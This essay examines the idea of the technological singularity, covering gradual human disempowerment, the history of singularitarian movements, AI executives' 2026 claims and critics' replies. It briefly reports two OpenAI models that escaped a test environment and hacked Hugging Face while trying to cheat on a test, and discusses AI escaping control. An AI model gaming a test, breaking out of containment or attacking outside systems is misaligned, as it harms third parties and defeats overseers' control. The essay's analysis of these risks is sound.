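The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after something else took over their work. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their role in their own institutions in a similar way, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also can't run without human work, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing to work. Workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI replaces most workers, people will have less to spend and nothing to gain by striking.

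People could lose power even if no AI rebels. Each AI could do exactly what its owner asks while the competitive pressure Hendrycks describes leads companies and governments to stop leaving decisions to people. States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They need little tax from their citizens, who therefore have less power to demand a say, and rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Even dictators have needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, and AI could remove that limit on their power too.

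Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that destroyed its believers used to disappear with them. It could outlast them if AI systems also spread it. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example of machines spreading a cultural pattern. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. People posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out the same personality in other companies' AI.

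A tax-funded income for everyone would make people even more dependent on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but lose influence, like the musicians in their first 20 generations. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

Other evidence suggests that institutions don't always abandon people they don't need. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners have working relatives, and they live in countries that still need workers and soldiers. Norway is better evidence that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. It was a democracy long before it discovered a large oil field in 1969, and it has remained one, though it too still needs its people to work.

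### Cooperation and what each side can offer

The strongest evolutionary case for optimism is that selection also produces cooperation. The journalist Robert Wright argued this in *Nonzero* (2000), whose introduction Kurzweil's website republished as *The Storm Before the Calm* (Wright, 2001). Wright sees non-zero-sum games multiplying through the history of life and of human society. In these games both players can win or both can lose, unlike in tennis, where one player's gain is the other's loss. New technology gives people more ways to benefit one another, and they develop institutions, such as markets and treaties, to take advantage of them. Wright accepts that the strong often exploit the weak, but thinks mutual benefit outweighs exploitation in the long run.

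Wright explains in Time's *Games Species Play* how selection can favour cooperation. Genes in the same cell survive or die together, so selection removes those that don't work well with the rest. Vampire bats share blood with others that found none, because they may need the favour returned another night. These examples show that competition can reward cooperation as well as selfishness, and they explain why people have built societies of millions of strangers.

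Both kinds of cooperation require each side to have something the other needs. A bat that could never return a meal would be a poor partner, and people might be in the same position with far more capable machines. Economists point out that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. An AI that earns $1,000 an hour designing chips might benefit from paying a person $10 to sort its documents. But if another AI can sort them for a cent's worth of electricity, the person can't charge much more than a cent. People would still trade with AIs, but they might not earn enough to live on.

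Wright doesn't claim that a good outcome is certain. He writes that "we could blow up the world" and that people have to choose how history continues.

### Changing what competition rewards

People have changed what competition rewards before, without a world government. Britain banned children under nine from cotton mills in 1819, but the ban had little effect because nobody enforced it properly. The Factory Act of 1833 extended the ban to most textile mills and appointed inspectors. Mills still competed with each other, but it became much harder for them to gain an advantage by employing young children.

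Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures for AI, including limits on what it may own or decide, and taxes on its earnings to subsidise human work. They also suggest AI delegates that would bargain on people's behalf at machine speed. They expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them, and countries without the rule may pull ahead.

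Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens the harm but leave out the feedback that would check it. People organise, vote and sometimes fight when they expect to lose their income and influence. Their beliefs can matter as much as the technology, just as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by people's expectation of the technological singularity, which could come before superintelligence.

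The objection is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do think people can still intervene. The objection is right that resistance could change the outcome, although social conflict could also lead to something worse. Resistance is likely to work better early, while employers and governments still need people who can refuse to cooperate. A general strike would stop most economies today, but it would have little effect once machines did most of the work.

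## Who proclaims the singularity, and the charge that it is a faith

If people's expectations can change the outcome, it matters who tells them that the singularity is coming. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies announced that it had begun or was close. The idea reached their industry through a small movement of enthusiasts that critics have long described as a religion.

### From a mailing list to the AI companies

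The first organised believers called themselves extropians, after "extropy", a word invented as the opposite of entropy, the physical measure of disorder. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later ran a mailing list for people interested in AI, life extension, space colonies and libertarian politics. Nick Bostrom was active on the list as a graduate student, according to *More Everything Forever*, Becker's (2025) critical history of these ideas. In 1998 Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which aimed to use technology to overcome ageing and the limits of the human mind.

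An extropian coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed a singularity was coming. The word later came to mean someone who works to bring one about. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote a set of principles for singularitarians and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He wanted superintelligence to arrive sooner, but within eight months he began to worry that it might not be benevolent.

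The institute ran the Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012, with early support from Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Critics also spoke, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter at the first summit. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Google bought the company in 2014.

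Kurzweil also co-founded Singularity University, a training organisation for entrepreneurs and executives, with money from Google, Autodesk and other firms. The university took over the summits after 2012, and the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil joined Google as a director of engineering in 2012, at the invitation of its co-founder Larry Page. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

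Some of the people who now announce the singularity were hoping for it long before they had much evidence, which is a reason to check carefully what they mean.

### The announcements of 2026

"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* in July 2026. He said he had been waiting for it his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) points out that OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The two models were trying to cheat on the test, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

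Other company heads made similar statements, several of which appear in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things" and that we are in the singularity. Hassabis said that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential". By December, Altman had said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders' *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026).

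| Speaker | Date | Where humanity stands | Closest sense of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | June 2025 | "Past the event horizon" | Steady acceleration |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | In the "foothills" | An approach, without a break so far |
| Altman | July 2026 | "In the singularity" | Steady acceleration |
| Musk | July 2026 | "In the Singularity" | Superhuman ability at many tasks |
| Altman | December 2026 | "On the eve" | Vinge's horizon and an intelligence explosion |

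Altman's three statements are inconsistent, because humanity can't have been in the singularity in July and on the eve of it in December. His first and last statements are compatible, since anything that falls into a black hole passes the event horizon before it reaches the singularity.

The July statement is hard to test because Altman describes progress as one smooth curve. Such a curve has no point where growth suddenly speeds up, so no measurement could show that the singularity began in 2026 rather than 1990. Quiroz-Gutierrez makes a related point: on Altman's gradual view, people can treat every new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Altman's statement therefore amounts to the acceleration claim under a more dramatic name, and Amodei's term is more accurate.

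Musk's evidence is true but insufficient, because Vinge's singularity requires superintelligence, and computers have long been superhuman at single tasks, such as arithmetic since the 1940s and chess since the 1990s. A claim from outside the companies has the same problem. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) reports that Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, thinks the singularity may have been reached because AI solves mathematical problems that people can't. That is strong evidence of superhuman mathematical ability, but a break in history would have to extend far beyond mathematics.

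Altman's December remarks are closer to what Vinge and Good meant. He said that once models are much smarter than people, it is hard to intuit what they can do or how quickly. He also said he was not very confident that "full RSI" would go well for people. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI keeps building better AI with little or no human help. He wants limits on how fast and how far it may go, at least until people get smarter. His call for limits implies that full RSI hasn't happened yet, and his doubts are a marked change from "hugely positive" five months earlier.

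In the same interview, Altman said AI might make things so cheap that GDP falls while people live much better. Economists already adjust output for falling prices, though they measure free goods poorly. But if his forecast is consistent with both a rise and a fall in output, economic growth can't test it. He would have to name another measure in advance, such as life expectancy or the hours a typical household must work to pay its bills.

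### The rebuttals

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney answered Altman in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They take the singularity to mean a machine that exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself, and they argue that current AI does neither. A language model's internal numbers are fixed after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack.

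This is correct about a single model, but Good's argument only requires a machine that designs a better successor, not one that changes itself. AI agents already do part of that design work. The fixed numbers do make a fast singularity less likely. Vinge's takeoff of less than a hundred hours is hard to achieve if every improvement has to wait for a new training run.

A better objection is that people still direct the process. Axios notes that they choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. In *Forbes*, the technology executive Robert Szczerba found "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control" (quoted in Coleman, 2026, *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). METR's later findings at Anthropic are evidence of feedback, but not of runaway feedback or a loss of human control over it.

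Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that an AI in a true singularity would set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that hacked Hugging Face were still working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Jackson's conditions are reasonable tests for the claim of a break in evolution, but they are stricter than an intelligence explosion requires, because machines under human control could still design more capable machines.

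### The comparison with the end times

Vinge himself noticed the resemblance to religion. In the afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, he called it an ironic accident that evidence of a singularity was appearing just as the year 2000 stirred up interest in transcendental events. The extropian Max More said in 1994 that technology would soon be able to meet a human need for transcendence. Critics later called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", a phrase from a novel by Ken MacLeod.

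Some of the evidence for this comparison is anecdotal. Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen* describes a believer who expected potato chips to bring sublime ecstasy after the singularity, and likens this to a Sunday-school Heaven. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* discusses the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who closed his AI church in 2021 and relaunched it in 2023, with a couple of thousand followers by his own count. A church that small is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

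In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more careful comparison between popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil and ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, the present world is deeply unsatisfactory, a perfect one will soon replace it, and people will live there in new and better bodies.

Kurzweil fits this pattern well. His father died in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22, and Becker traces his interest in future technology to that loss. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's belongings and expects AI to recreate him from them, along with DNA from his grave and other people's memories of him. He also expects people who reach 2029 in good health to be able to live for centuries. But Good and Vinge fit the pattern badly, since neither promised that people would be saved.

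The philosopher John Gray argued from history instead. *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) describes educated Victorians who turned to séances after Darwin had weakened their faith, and Bolsheviks who hoped that science would one day raise the dead. Gray sees Kurzweil as a successor to both. This history is good evidence that people who lose their religion can still wish to escape death and look to science for a way to do it. But it can't show whether machines will be able to improve themselves, because that doesn't depend on what anyone hopes to gain from it.

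The comparison does affect how much weight to give believers' confidence. If someone would expect the singularity whatever the evidence, their expectation is not evidence about whether it will happen. How believers respond to failed predictions is a good sign of whether they think this way. According to Becker, Kurzweil expected the resolution of brain scanners to double about every year, but the best non-invasive scans of living people in 2024 were not much sharper than in 2000. Kurzweil also expected the 2020s to bring molecular computing and nanotechnology that could make almost any product. He has still kept 2045 as the date of the singularity.

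That looks like faith, but Kurzweil's record is mixed. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the best human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. His date of 2029 for human-level AI once seemed much too early, but some forecasters now expect it sooner. Others do respond to evidence. Yudkowsky reversed his view of superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later.

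### Inevitability and human choice

Becker thinks singularity writers share an "ideology of technological salvation", in which computing solves every problem, including death. He objects most to their treating technological progress as inevitable, which would mean that nobody is responsible for what they build. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, continued because companies planned and paid for it.

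This argument weakens the claim that a singularity *will* happen, though not the claim that it *could*. Becker gives the example of the top speed of human travel, which rose exponentially from the first steam trains until 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 40,000 kilometres an hour. It has hardly changed since, because going much faster would have cost more than governments were willing to spend. AI companies, by contrast, are still raising enormous sums.

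His forecasts about AI have been less accurate. He wrote that human-level AI was probably a long way off, and quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 2024 warning that another "AI winter", a long period of little progress, might be near. AI progress has sped up since then.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had raised the issue of human agency earlier. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he pointed out that translation software relies on the work of human translators, who get no credit or payment. Calling the software intelligent, he argued, hides those people. His argument is about fairness, and a machine built from human work could still surpass the people who did it.

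Lanier also argued, in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), that when a machine seems intelligent, it may be because the people judging it have lowered their standards. This is a real danger with chatbots, which people judge partly by how human they sound. The objection is much weaker against a mathematical proof checked by a computer, because the checking program applies the same rules however well the proof is written.

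### Shared ideologies and money

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in 2024. TESCREAL stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the race to build human-level AI and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They point to shared members, funders and ideas. Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

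The seven movements do share people, such as Bostrom and Thiel. But they are harder to treat as one ideology when Kurzweil wants to merge with superintelligence and Yudkowsky wants to stop anyone from building it. The history of eugenics is relevant to the claim that the singularity will be good, because people who promise a better humanity have to explain who decides what counts as better. It has no bearing on how fast AI will improve.

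One of their arguments, drawn from engineering, is that testers can check a bridge or a drug because its makers specify what it is for, but nobody can list all the conditions in which a system meant to do any task must work. This is a good reason to doubt any promise that such a system will be safe, whatever its builders believe.

Other critics look to commercial motives. In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) argues that the singularity is the guiding desire behind the push for general AI, and that developing AI helps establish the business corporation as the main authority in society. The idea does attract money. Axios reports that the startup Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced in August that he was leaving with several top researchers to start a company that aims to automate AI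 research.

A founder seeking investors has a reason to exaggerate how close the singularity is, but people who dismiss it can have financial motives too. According to Coleman, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, called talk of the singularity and conscious AI "made up". Public alarm could lead to rules that reduce his sales. These motives are a reason to trust outside measurements more than executives' statements on either side, though even METR had to rely on data that Anthropic supplied.

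### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

The origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in a very small, dense state, was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it resembled religious creation. Still, astronomers accepted it after 1965 because radio telescopes had detected radiation left over from the early universe.

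Critics also hold the singularity's roots in fiction against it. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* called it "Sci-Fi's Faith-Based Initiative". George Dvorsky replied in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the author Ramez Naam, where he defended the predictive power of speculative fiction and argued that technology could escape our understanding and control. Machines that design better machines do appear in a 1932 story by John W. Campbell, but Jules Verne also sent people around the Moon in a novel a century before astronauts went there. Many ideas in fiction have come true and many more haven't, so an idea's appearance in a story is weak evidence for or against it.

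Anyone who rejects the hopeful forecasts because they sound religious has to treat warnings of catastrophe the same way. Thelot does so in *The AI Apocalypse*, and infers from the warnings' resemblance to older prophecies that they matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That inference is unsafe, because warnings about nuclear war in the 1950s also sounded like the Book of Revelation, and they were about weapons that existed. Policymakers need to know whether an AI could escape control and do great harm, and tracing the warnings to old anxieties doesn't answer that question.

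### What AI researchers think

Machine learning researchers outside the movement disagree about its central argument. In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences about a version of the intelligence explosion argument. In this version, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Twenty-nine per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

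Grace's team repeated the question in later surveys. The largest, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers in 2023, and a majority gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being right. Support for the argument had therefore grown little if at all in seven years, even though AI had improved greatly. The survey predates most of the evidence that AI speeds up AI research.

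Researchers' answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The questions sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.
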